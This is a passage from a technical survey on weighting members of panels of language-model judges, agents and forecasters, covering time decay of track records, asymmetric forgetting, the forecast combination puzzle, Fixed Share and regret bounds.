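In the three-judge panel, the strongest judge has 56% of the weight and loses its veto once φ exceeds about 0.28. Fixed share reduces deserved credit just as much as stale credit. It is most useful with exponential weights, where a member whose weight has fallen thousands of times behind would otherwise take very long to regain influence. A member that recovers can return quickly under fixed share because its weight never falls below φ/n.

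### Two designs for agent panels

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base. Each agent has a count of good outcomes and a count of bad ones, both starting at 1. While an agent is inactive, both counts shrink at a rate of 0.01 per round, which is a half-life of 69 rounds. The starting counts shrink too, so an inactive agent's estimated accuracy stays the same. Johnson argues that the decay stops early members from keeping their advantage, but this doesn't follow from the formulas. An agent's voting weight combines its estimated accuracy with a score based on how other agents regard it, and neither falls as uncertainty grows.

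After a long period of inactivity, an agent's next result affects its estimate more strongly. Suppose an agent has 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones and then does nothing for 500 rounds. Its counts shrink to 0.61 and 0.07, less than it had at the start. When it returns, its estimated accuracy is 89%, and a single bad outcome lowers that to 36%.

Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 artificial agents of seven types, including honest, careless, broken and manipulative ones. Over 500 rounds, the agents reviewed 1,000 items with known quality scores, with five reviewers per item. Johnson ran each set-up 30 times. Removing the reputation weights lowered the share of accepted items that were good from 82.6% to 79.4% when 40% of the agents were honest, and from 80.7% to 73.8% when 25% were. These results don't show that the decay helped, because Johnson used the same decay rate in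 every run.

The protocol also scores its members differently from the panels discussed so far. In the simulation, a vote usually counts as correct if it agrees with the panel's own weighted verdict, with 15% of these scores flipped at random to represent noise. That can make stale credit permanent. If the three judges scored themselves by their own verdict, the declined judge would be scored as right every time, because its veto decides the verdict, and the other two would be scored as right in only 54% of cases. No form of time decay would end the veto, since the newest results would be as misleading as the oldest. Johnson's protocol partly guards against this by heavily penalizing agents that approved an item if a later dispute overturns the approval.

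*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) applies decay to the estimate instead. It describes a system that decides which claim to keep when two agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory. An agent's trust score is its share of correct claims, as confirmed from outside the system, and it moves back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. By default, trust makes up a third of a claim's score. The rest comes from the quality of the evidence and the age of the claim, which has its own half-life of 24 hours. If two claims score within 0.05 of each other, the system keeps both. For example, if two claims differ only in their agents' trust scores, 0.9 and 0.5, the more trusted agent's claim wins by 0.13. If that agent has been inactive for 30 days, its claim still wins, by 0.07. After 60 days the lead is only 0.03,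 so the system keeps both claims.

Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate trust score for each subject, so an agent with a strong record in programming starts at 0.5 when it first makes a medical claim. This prevents one kind of stale credit without any decay, but it makes each record shorter and noisier. In a test with artificial data, the system settled 57.7% of conflicts and got 69.2% of those right. When every source had neutral trust, it settled only 32.6% and got 63.2% of those right. Trust records were clearly useful, but the test didn't compare half-lives, so the choice of 30 days is untested.

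### What the clock counts

Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor discounts old results only as new feedback arrives, so a judge that has done nothing for six months returns with its full record. Cairn keeps the same kind of record but discounts it by elapsed time, with a half-life of three days. Neither method is always better, because discounting by case gives members with long records the same amount of evidence, while discounting by time makes their evidence equally recent.

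The difference between discounting by days and discounting by cases is large when some members are much busier than others. With a 30-day half-life, the effective memory is about 43 days, which holds about 4,300 cases for a judge with 100 scored cases a day and about 6 for a judge with one a week. With an effective memory of 50 cases, the busy judge's record covers half a day and the other judge's covers almost a year. Discounting by days makes sense for changes that happen whether or not the panel is working, such as an unannounced update to a hosted model. Counting cases is more natural if each batch of cases differs from the last.

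When reputation is a running total rather than an average, discounting it by days elapsed also shrinks large leads. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) models users' reputations on question-and-answer sites with a discount factor of 0.96 per day of inactivity. A reputation built on 5 interactions fades to the baseline in about a month, and one built on 500 or 1,000 lasts only about five months.

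The clock can also count changes to the member. The record then stays intact until the developer changes the model, its instructions or the software around it, at which point the panel discounts everything earlier. This preserves the most evidence, but it misses unannounced changes and does nothing when the cases change or the other members improve. A panel can combine all three clocks by giving each result the weight

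λ^(cases since) × 2^(−days since / h) × ρ^(changes since)

where ρ is the fraction of its weight that a result keeps after each change. For forecasters, age should run from the date of the forecast rather than the resolution of the question, because a forecast that resolved yesterday may have come from a version that is a year old.

If a panel stops consulting members with low scores, those members get no new results, so their scores can recover only if they decay with elapsed time. In simulations of Cairn, agents with bad records received few requests, and their scores drifted back towards neutral until other agents used them again. Those that were still unreliable then lost their reputation again. Decay thus works as a periodic retest, although real users bear the harm when an agent fails it. Chard and colleagues also warn that Cairn applies decay only when someone looks up a score, so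 a program that saves a copy keeps using the old score until it looks it up again.

### Losing credit faster than gaining it

A single discount factor has to be slow enough to measure skill and fast enough to notice a decline. A two-speed record avoids that compromise by keeping a slow average and a fast average and comparing them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use one to weight language models that answer the same question. Their slow average counts all of a model's past quality scores equally. The fast average F moves part of the way towards each new quality score q:

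F ← F + α(q − F)

with α = 0.30 if q is below F and α = 0.08 otherwise. Half of a drop in quality therefore shows up within two cases, while half of a recovery takes more than eight. One factor in the model's weight is the ratio of the fast average to the slow one, raised to the power 1.5 and capped at 1 so that a good run earns no bonus. If a model's quality falls from a steady 0.9 to a steady 0.6, the fast average is down to 0.65 after five cases. The weight has then lost almost 40% from this factor alone, even though a long slow average has barely moved.

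One argument for this asymmetry is that the two possible errors do different amounts of harm. In the three-judge panel, a stale veto loses more than four times as much as a deserved one gains, so a short run of mistakes can be reason enough to remove the veto. Another is that a member may behave well only until the panel trusts it. Zhang and colleagues also make recovery depend on good work rather than time, so that marks against a model fade faster once it has given several acceptable answers in a row. Their complete system got 66.8% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 59.3% for the best alternative. But the system also checks each answer before counting it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the two-speed record.

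A serious drawback of asymmetric rules is that they penalise members for ordinary variation. If results are scored only as right or wrong, Zhang and colleagues' fast average settles around 71% for a judge with a constant accuracy of 90%, and around 38% for one with a constant accuracy of 70%. Graded quality scores vary less, so the bias is smaller when a model's work is consistent.

The same thing happens if good results fade faster than bad ones, as in *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which gives good and bad behaviour separate forgetting factors. Suppose the factors are 0.98 for correct verdicts and 0.99 for mistakes. Mistakes then have twice the effective memory of correct verdicts, which subtracts log 2 from every judge's log-odds weight when the record is long. The three judges' pre-decline weights drop from 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85 to 1.50, 0.15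 and 0.15. The rule is meant to make the panel more careful about giving credit, but it raises the strongest judge's share of the total weight from 56% to 83%.

A panel can avoid this bias by computing the weights from a symmetric record and using the fast average only as an alarm. A plain average of the last 20 cases would be enough for the alarm. For a judge with 90% accuracy, that average has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be clear, but a fall to 85% could easily be chance.

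## How much history to keep

With a short memory, a panel's estimates are noisy. With a long one, they are out of date. A simple model shows where the best length lies. Suppose that a judge's accuracy moves steadily in one direction by d per case, and that the panel estimates it by averaging the last W results. The results in the window are on average about W/2 cases old, so the estimate lags behind the true accuracy by about dW/2. Chance adds a variance of v/W, where v is the variance of a single result. The expected squared error is therefore about

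d²W²/4 + v/W

and it is smallest at

W = (2v/d²)^(1/3).

A judge with 80% accuracy has v = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If its accuracy drifts by one percentage point every 10 cases, the best window is about 68 cases, and the typical error is 6 points. If it drifts by one point every 100 cases, the best window is about 317 cases, and the typical error is just under 3 points.

Nobody knows d in advance, but a rough guess is good enough, since a tenfold error in d changes the window less than fivefold. In the faster example, doubling the best window raises the typical error from 5.9 points to 7.6, and halving it raises the error to 7.0. The error is 13.9 points at four times the best length and 9.7 at a quarter of it, so the shorter window is safer when a panel is in doubt. Exponential discounting reaches the same minimum error, so the choice between these two rules matters much less than the length of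 the memory. Discounting does this with an effective memory half as long as the best window, which here means 34 cases and a discount factor of about 0.97.

Hosted models often change in jumps, though it is convenient to assume they drift steadily. After a jump, the ideal window starts at the change, so it is short at first and then grows. A fixed window, such as the 12 weeks that some COVID-19 forecasters chose, can't adjust in this way.

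### Demoting a judge that is still good

With a 50-case window, the strongest judge in the three-judge panel loses its veto whenever it got 42 or fewer of the last 50 cases right. A judge that is still 90% accurate scores this low about 12% of the time, and the panel's accuracy then drops from 90% to 86.8% until the judge's score recovers.

The table compares this loss with the loss from a stale veto after the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. It assumes the other two judges keep their correct weights.

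| Window | Share of time a 90% judge lacks its veto | Resulting mistakes per 1,000 cases | Extra mistakes after one fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 12% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 cases | 4% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 200 cases | 0.5% | 0.2 | 5.2 |

If such a fall happens once in 1,000 cases, the 100-case window leads to the fewest extra mistakes of the three, about 3.9 in total. If it happens once in 10,000, the 200-case window leads to about 7 extra mistakes over that period, the 100-case window 15 and the 50-case window 40. Whoever runs a panel therefore needs some idea of how often its members change before deciding that a window is too long.

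### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists faced this problem long before panels of language models existed. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger proposed weighting two forecasts to minimize the error variance of the combination. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a version in which each forecast starts with a weight of 0.5, the natural choice when neither has a record.

In *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, Diebold and Pauly (1987) argued that the weights used to combine forecasts should change over time because economies do. One of their techniques was rolling weighted least squares, a regression of outcomes on forecasts that moves forward in time and weights past observations unequally. Another let the regression coefficients vary. Using numerical examples, they argued that combining forecasts systematically could greatly reduce errors when the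 economy's structure changes.

Real data were less encouraging. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, combined forecasts of economic growth from up to 73 predictors per country, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than a simple forecast based only on past growth. Combinations often beat that simple forecast, but the most successful ones, such as the plain mean, reacted least to recent performance. Stock and Watson called the tendency of simple combinations to beat elaborate ones the "forecast combination puzzle".

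Part of the answer is that weights are hard to estimate. Take two forecasters with independent errors, and let k* be the best weight for the first. Any other weight k adds

(k − k*)² (e₁ + e₂)

to the expected squared error, where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasters' mean squared errors. Equal weights are wrong by the distance between k* and 0.5. Weights estimated from n past results are wrong by their own chance error, which is roughly 2k*(1 − k*)/√n if the forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution. Estimation pays only if the second quantity is smaller than the first.

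With mean squared errors of 0.1 and 0.2, k* is two thirds, and estimated weights need about 7 past results to break even with a simple average. With errors of 0.10 and 0.12, k* is 0.545 and they need about 120. Even perfect weights would then lower the squared error by less than 1%. The survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes this explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed in 2009 that a simple average can win when the best weights are close to equal. The explanation also requires the possible gain to be small. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Elliott derived limits on that gain in 2011 and found that it is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

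Instability makes the problem worse because it limits n. With a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, the effective memory is 20 results, which take five years to collect. With 20 results, estimated weights beat equal ones only if one forecaster's squared error is at least about 1.5 times the other's. Stock and Watson noted that their finding was hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable world. It is less surprising in an unstable world, where old results are misleading and there are too few new ones to replace them.

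A panel may also be unable to tell whether its weights help. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights for the same forecasters must be surprisingly different before the difference in accuracy is meaningful, because the variability of the forecasters can hide it. In the three-judge panel, log-odds and equal weights lead to different verdicts in only 13% of cases, so the panel would need about 500 labelled cases to show with reasonable confidence that log-odds weights are better.

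The puzzle persists with newer methods. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to combine two standard families of time-series models. On a large public archive of time series, the network beat a plain average of two similar networks, one for each family, in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Its forecasts were more accurate than the best published results on that archive, so the margin was narrow because the average was strong, not because the network was weak.

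Equal weights don't always win, though. If one forecaster is far better than the rest, averaging loses that advantage. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish combining forecasts to match the best single forecaster (adaptation) from combining them to beat every forecaster (improvement). Using a method without considering which situation applies can itself produce the puzzle.

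### Shrinking towards equal weights

A panel doesn't have to choose between estimated and equal weights. It can move part of the way from one to the other:

weight = 1/n + s (estimated weight − 1/n)

where n is now the number of members and s is between 0 and 1. For the two forecasters above, the best value is

s = D² / (D² + V)

with D the distance of the best weight from 0.5 and V the variance of the estimated weight. If their squared errors are 0.10 and 0.12, s is about 0.30 after 50 results and 0.81 after 500. At the break-even point of 120 results, s is 0.5, and the compromise loses only half as much as either extreme. The panel has to guess D, but a poor guess is not a disaster, since no value of s between 0 and 1 does worse on average than the worse of the two extremes.

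The formula resembles the fixed share rule, but fixed share repeatedly changes the stored weights, so its effect builds up. This formula leaves the record intact and shrinks only the weight in use. Qian, Rolling and colleagues get a similar effect by including the simple average as another candidate forecast. Their method learns how much to rely on that average, and in their tests it avoided most of the error added by estimating weights.

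Shrinkage corrects for noise but does little about stale credit. If a judge has 2,000 old results, its estimate is precise and V is tiny, so the formula barely changes its weight, even if those results no longer predict its performance. So the panel should first decide how much history to keep, then shrink according to the number of results that remain.

### Letting the data set the window

Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, let the window change length by itself. Their members are labellers, such as simple programs or small classifiers, that vote on yes-or-no questions. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the method infers accuracy from how often the labellers agree. With votes written as +1 and −1 and independent errors, the average product of two labellers' votes is

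Cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

where p is a labeller's accuracy. Three labellers give three such products, which are enough to solve for each accuracy:

p₁ = (1 + √(C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃)) / 2.

For judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, and the formula returns 0.9 for the first. All three must be better than chance, because three judges that are usually wrong would agree just as often.

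The method chooses the window by comparing the agreement rates over the last case with those over the last two, then the last two with the last four, and so on. It keeps doubling the window as long as chance could explain the largest difference in the rates. When that difference is too large, it stops and uses the shorter window. It then turns the accuracies into log-odds weights.

Mazzetto and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimated accuracies is within a constant factor of the best bound that any window up to the maximum length could give. As in the formula for W, that bound is the sum of a noise term that shrinks as the window lengthens and a drift term that grows. The method needs no prior guess about the speed of the drift. However, with their experimental settings and a weakest labeller at 70% accuracy, the constant exceeds 4,000, so for a panel with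 a few hundred cases the theorem gives no useful limit on the error.

The method's high threshold also makes it slow to respond to change. For three labellers and the published settings, the difference between the last r cases and the last 2r must exceed about 3.6/√r. If the strongest of the three judges falls from 90% to 60%, its products with the others fall from 0.32 to 0.08. When half of the longer window predates the fall, the two windows differ by half of that change, or 0.12, so the method would typically shorten its window only after about 950 cases. That may be acceptable when cases are plentiful but correct answers are scarce. A panel with correct answers could apply the same doubling rule directly to accuracy and, with a threshold of two standard errors, detect the fall after about 16 cases. That threshold would cause many false alarms if the panel applied the rule after every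 case.

In an artificial test with 20,000 items, two of the three labellers had an accuracy of 0.9 and the third had 0.6, and the weak labeller's role passed to a different one twice. The adaptive window shrank after each change, with some delay, and then grew again. In another test, six labellers had to recognize rallies in frames from a tennis broadcast. Long fixed windows did well on the original sequence, probably because a few labellers were reliable throughout. When Mazzetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the labellers' names about once every 1,000 frames, long windows did worse, while the adaptive window stayed competitive with the best fixed length.

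The most informative experiment used photographs of animals. Six classifiers checked for attributes such as spots or the color orange, and their votes were used to distinguish horses and sheep from giraffes and bobcats. Every 4,000 images, the mix within each group switched, for example from 90% horses to 90% sheep.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.6% |
| Last 32 images | 58.6% |
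| Last 128 images | 59.9% |
| Last 256 images | 60.8% |
| Last 1,024 images | 62.3% |
| Last 4,096 images | 59.3% |
| All past images | 55.5% |
| Adaptive window | 62.5% |

Keeping the full history scored 5 points lower than ignoring the record, a gap that directly measures the harm from stale credit. But every window shorter than 256 images also did worse than equal weights, except a window of one image, which amounts to a majority vote. The adaptive window only matched the best fixed window, 1,024 images, but nobody could have picked that size in advance without labels. The drift in this test was artificial, as it was in the other tests where adapting clearly helped.

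Language-model judges would also violate the assumption of independent errors, and a method based on agreement would mistake their shared errors for accuracy.

### Learning how fast to forget

Instead of cutting the record off at one point, a panel can learn a weight for each past period. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, do this for the data used to train a prediction model. Their method, RIDER, gives the dataset from k periods ago the weight

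βₖ = α₁/K + α₂ [k = 1] + α₃ θ^(k−1) / Σⱼ θ^(j−1)

where K is the number of periods, the bracket is 1 for the latest period and 0 for all others, and the three α values add up to 1. The first part treats all periods equally, the second uses only the newest and the third decays exponentially. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from the fit, chooses the α values and θ.

Jeong and colleagues assume that the world changes through many small random shifts, and derive how best to weight past data under that assumption. If the samples are so small that noise outweighs the shifts, pooling all the data is best. If the shifts dominate, the best weights depend on how the shifts persist. In one standard model of persistence, the newest period gets extra weight and all others share the rest equally. In another, the best weights decay exponentially. Exponential discounting can therefore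 be optimal, but only for particular kinds of change.

In practice, learning the weights did little better than choosing a good half-life. Jeong and colleagues predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, refitting the model every week from 2006 to 2012. Their learned weights beat both equal pooling and a 10-week window, but did not differ significantly in performance from exponential weights with a half-life chosen by cross-validation. On average, the learned weights looked exponential. On a set of yearbook portraits, a further round of training with RIDER improved 10 of 11 existing methods, by up to 5.6 percentage points, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from that of the extra training.

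A panel could weight past weeks of its members' track records in the same way. But it would have to choose three settings instead of one half-life, and it usually has far fewer scored results than a model has training data.

### How many labels weights need

The study by Zhu and colleagues shows when a panel of language-model judges has enough labels. It used RewardBench and three other datasets. LLMBar tests whether judges recognize the answer that follows instructions, SummEval contains human ratings of summaries, and Arena100K contains people's preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the mean squared error of the panel's output with the most labels used for fitting. The regression column gives the result for the better of two simple regression methods, which can also account for overlap between judges.

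| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Plain mean | Log-odds weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.228 |

On RewardBench and Arena100K, estimating weights from hundreds of labels gave almost no improvement over the plain mean, as the forecast combination puzzle would suggest. On SummEval, log-odds weights were worse than the plain mean. LLMBar is the exception, because the plain mean there was barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25, and the best single judge did better, at 0.219. Weights are clearly worth estimating when some judges are good at a task and others are close to guessing.

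Zhu and colleagues also tested log-odds weights with far fewer labels. With 16 labels, the error was 0.260 on LLMBar and 0.267 on Arena100K, both worse than always predicting 50%. With 64 labels, the LLMBar error fell to 0.205, so a few dozen labels can be enough where judges differ a lot.

Choosing a method also requires labels. Zhu and colleagues compared a default method, fixed in advance for each type of task, with a procedure that also used the same few labels to choose the judges and the weighting method. With 16 or 64 labels, this procedure had a higher error than the default in seven of eight comparisons, though the difference was negligible in one of them. On RewardBench with 64 labels, its error was 0.032, compared with 0.025 for the default. A more cautious version switched from the default only when the alternative was better by a clear margin, and it avoided most of the added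 error.

For moderate budgets, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose between the resulting panels. The exact split made little difference in their tests. Shrinkage, which here means starting from a simple weighted score and adding corrections only for vote patterns with enough cases, mattered more. On LLMBar, a table that stores a separate answer for every vote pattern had an error of 0.203. Shrinkage reduced the error to 0.183, the same as for the simple methods.

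The labels were split by source item, not by date, so these figures apply to a panel whose members and cases stay the same. The 68-case window from the drift example gives a panel about as many usable labels as the 64-label test, but some of the panel's labels are already out of date. With that many labels, it is reasonable to estimate one weight per judge, shrunk towards equality, but the weighting method should be chosen beforehand.

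## Following the best member when the best member changes

The methods described so far estimate each member's accuracy and turn the estimates into weights. Online learning instead puts a limit on the panel's regret, which is how much the panel's loss exceeds that of a stated comparison. The limit requires no assumptions about how members or cases behave. Whether it protects a panel from stale credit depends on the comparison.

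In the standard setting, which researchers call prediction with expert advice, each case is one round:

1. Each of the n members gives its output.
2. The panel combines the outputs using its current weights.
3. The outcome becomes known, and each member receives a loss between 0 and 1.
4. The panel multiplies each member's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

These are the exponential weights described earlier, under the name Hedge. The theory takes the panel's loss to be the weighted average of its members' losses. A panel that averages probabilities with these weights gets a Brier score no worse than this average. A weighted vote can do worse, so for votes the theory describes a panel that follows one member picked at random, using the weights as probabilities.

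Over T cases, Hedge loses at most

ln n / η + ηT/8

more than the best single member. A higher η finds the best member sooner but overreacts to individual results. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows how to choose η when T is known in advance. At the best value for this formula, the limit is √(T ln n / 2). For three members and 1,000 cases that is 23.4 units of loss, or 0.023 per case, and for 100,000 cases it is only 0.0023 per case. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For the log score it is stronger still. With η = 1, the panel loses at most ln n in total, which is 2.3 for ten forecasters, however many cases there are.

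Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, call the difference between a panel's loss and that of its best single member static regret, and point out that it is meaningful only when one member performs well throughout. For example, if one of two members loses 0.2 per case and the other 0.3, and they swap rates after 500 cases, each has lost 250 after 1,000 cases. Hedge with η = 0.5 has lost 250.05, so its static regret is almost zero, but a panel that always followed the better member would have lost only 200. Hedge lost about 1.4 more than that panel in the first half, then followed the worse member for nearly all of the second. Equal weights would also have lost 250, so weighting members by their track records did not reduce the panel's total loss.

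### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, replaced the comparison. They divide the cases into stretches, each with its own best member, and measure the panel against the best such sequence. Lu and Zhang call the result tracking regret. The Fixed Share algorithm keeps it low by adding one step to Hedge. After each case, the panel computes

w′ᵢ = wᵢ exp(−η lossᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−η lossⱼ)

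and then

wᵢ = (1 − φ) w′ᵢ + φ/n.

The second line is the fixed share rule described earlier, which keeps every weight at or above φ/n. In the two-member example, Hedge leaves the trailing member with about one part in 70 billion of the weight after 500 cases, while fixed share with φ = 1% never leaves it with less than half a percent.

For the log score, Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give the limit on the regret against the best sequence with k changes as

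(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k

when the panel sets φ to k/(T − 1), the share of cases at which the best member changes. The (k + 1) ln n is the price of finding the best member in each stretch. The rest is the price of not knowing when the changes come. Ten forecasters, 1,000 cases and three changes give a limit of about 30, or 0.03 per case. If the best member changes every 100 cases, the limit settles near 0.08 per case and doesn't shrink as the record grows. The theorem then promises nothing to a panel that chases leads smaller than that.

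The members can also be versions of a single model. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses Fixed Share to choose among window lengths, and adds the cost of trading to each version's loss. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) runs a copy of a learning algorithm for each possible start of the current period, and uses Fixed Share to find the right copy. If it is unclear which half-life suits a panel, Fixed Share could choose among versions with different half-lives, though each added version would increase the ln n term in the regret bound.

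### How fast each rule recovers

In the two-member example, one member leads by 0.1 per case for 500 cases and then trails by 0.1 per case, with η set to 0.5. Under plain Hedge, the weights become equal again only after another 500 cases, because the other member must first make up the entire earlier lead.

With a discount factor of 0.98, the leader's advantage in discounted loss levels off at 0.1 × 50 = 5, which gives it odds of e^2.5, or a weight of 92%. The advantage t cases after the reversal is 10 × 0.98ᵗ − 5, which reaches zero after one half-life, about 34 cases. With Fixed Share and φ = 1%, the leader's weight levels off at 91%, and the members' weights are equal about 35 cases after the reversal.

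| Rule | Leader's weight after 500 cases | Cases until level | Cases until level if the lead is 0.5 | Loss above the ideal over 1,000 cases, with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 100% | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.98 | 92% | 34 | 34 | 13 |
| Fixed Share, φ = 1% | 91% | 35 | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed Share, φ = 0.1% | 99% | 79 | 22 | 10 |

Discounting and Fixed Share seem to adapt at similar speeds when the best member's lead is small, but Fixed Share adapts faster when that member's performance collapses. If the gap is 0.5 per case, discounting still takes one half-life to switch, because the old leader's larger accumulated lead offsets the new leader's faster gains. Fixed Share needs only 13 cases, because its floor on the weights limits how large a lead can accumulate. This is a good reason to prefer Fixed Share when members fail suddenly, as after a faulty update.

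The smaller share rate recovers more slowly but still loses less overall. A 1% share keeps about 9% of the weight on the worse member at all times, and if the best member changes only once in 1,000 cases, this loses more than the faster recovery saves. The figures depend on the version of the algorithm. In the original, each member's share goes only to the other members, so with two members a 1% share acts like a 2% share here. The leader's weight is then 83%, and recovery takes about 24 cases.

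These results are much better than the theory promises. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a limit that amounts to

ln n / η + ηT/8 + (k/η) ln(n/φ) + ((T − 1 − k)/η) ln(1/(1 − φ))

for k changes. With φ = 1% and the other settings of the example it comes to about 95, far above the actual 14 and even above the 50 that Hedge lost. On records of this length, the case for Fixed Share rests on how it behaves in examples and in data, not on the theorem.

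*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses data from the storage company Backblaze to combine forecasts of how many hard drives of each model will fail. In the quarterly forecasts, Fixed Share beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 units of log score at every share rate of at least 1/T. The best sequence with three changes, chosen in hindsight, was ahead by only 355. A mixture can beat a sequence that follows one forecaster at a time, unless the sequence picks the best forecaster in every round, and that sequence was ahead by 491. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 units in the quarterly forecasts and 408 in the yearly ones. A plain average beat the best single forecaster by 402 in the quarterly forecasts, so almost all of the benefit came from combining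 the forecasts rather than from tracking the best one, which is the forecast combination puzzle here too.

### Discounted regret and the long run

Chernov and Zhdanov (2014), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, build time decay into the comparison itself. After each case, the losses of the panel and of every member become

L ← λL + new loss

and the aim is to keep the panel's discounted loss close to that of the best member. For losses between 0 and 1, where averaging outputs never does worse than averaging losses, they prove that the difference is at most

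√(ln n / (1 − λ)).

With two members and λ = 0.98, the limit is 5.9. The effective memory is 50 cases, so this is about 0.12 per remembered case. The members in the example differ by only 0.1, so the theorem doesn't rule out following the worse one forever. For the log score, the limit is again ln n, or about 0.014 per remembered case, which is small enough to be useful.

Neither limit improves with time. Under Hedge, the permitted regret per case shrinks towards zero as the record grows, while under exponential discounting it stays constant. This is what Berrisch and Ziel mean by the loss of long-run guarantees. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the underlying condition, which is that the sum of the discounts must grow without bound. Exponential discounts don't meet this condition, because their sum never exceeds the effective memory. Polynomial weights of (k + 1)⁻ᵃ meet it if a is at most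 1. With a = 0.5, for example, the weights on 10,000 results add up to about 200. A panel that replaces its judges every few months loses little by giving up the long-run guarantee, because no record lasts long enough to benefit from it.

Chernov and Zhdanov also allow the discount factor to change from case to case, so the ln n limit for the log score covers the milder reset described earlier, which they call a "mild restart".

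Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that these forms of regret are all special cases of one formula:

Σ βₜ (panel's loss − comparison's loss).

The factor βₜ sets how much case t counts, and the comparison may change from case to case. The table shows four versions applied to plain Hedge in the two-member example.

| Regret | Comparison | Hedge after 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Best single member over all cases | 0.05 |
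| Tracking | Best sequence of members with one change | 50 |
| Adaptive | Best single member within any stretch of up to 500 cases | 49 |
| Discounted | Best single member, with losses discounted by 0.98 per case | 4.1 |

The discounted figure looks small but is close to the worst possible, which is 5.

Fixed Share limits all four without discounting its own record, because the discounts affect its settings only through their sum. A panel could therefore run Fixed Share and still let its owners judge it mainly on recent cases. An older method that applies the discounts directly has a smaller limit, but only for a single end date fixed in advance. Fixed Share's limits are loose over short periods. With ten members and stretches of up to 200 cases, its limit on adaptive regret is 29, or 0.15 per case.

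### When an old leader returns

A panel that discounts old results loses information it needs when old conditions return. It may grade computer programs for a month, then essays, then programs again. With a discount factor of 0.98, a result counts for 0.00004 of its original weight after 500 essays, so the panel has to learn again which member judges programs best. Fixed Share has the same problem because it gives every member the same small share, whether or not that member has ever led.

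Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth proposed a remedy in 2002, which they called mixing past posteriors. The panel replaces the equal share with a share of its own past weights:

w = (1 − φ) w′ + φ × (average of all past w′).

Former leaders then receive most of the share, and members that never did well receive almost none. In a panel of 100 with φ = 1%, Fixed Share gives each member 0.01% of the total weight per case. A former leader that has held 40% of the weight on average would receive 0.4% under this rule, 40 times as much. With η = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, its weight relative to the others grows by about 5% per case, so starting with 40 times the weight saves roughly 70 cases of catching up. The rule deliberately keeps some old credit, but φ limits how much weight that credit adds after each case.

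Remembering past leaders can also weaken the guarantee on regret. Suppose the lead passes back and forth 20 times between the same two of 100 forecasters over 10,000 cases. For the log score, Fixed Share's regret is at most 241. Before Robinson and Herbster's work, the best limit for an efficient method with memory was 298, because that method in effect counts the timing of each change twice, once to retire the old leader and once to bring in the new one. Their method avoids this double counting the first time a member takes the lead. They show that its limit is lower than Fixed Share's whenever at least one old leader returns, under mild assumptions about the size of the panel.

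Bousquet and Warmuth proved a better bound for averaging past weights when recent weights count for more, but their version has to store every past set of weights. Robinson and Herbster instead use geometric decay, which needs only a fixed amount of work per case. If a panel can tell programs from essays, it can keep a separate record for each subject, as Jlassi and colleagues do, and get the same benefit without any delay.

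### Members that are sometimes absent

A judge may be offline or too expensive to ask every time, and a forecaster may skip questions. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012) considers either counting a missing forecast as 50% or leaving the absent member out of the average. Counting it as 50% gives the member a Brier score of 0.25 on each missed question, which can greatly reduce a good member's weight. If the panel's score on those questions is 0.10 and η is 0.5, 100 absences reduce the member's weight about 1,800-fold relative to a member that scores as well as the panel.

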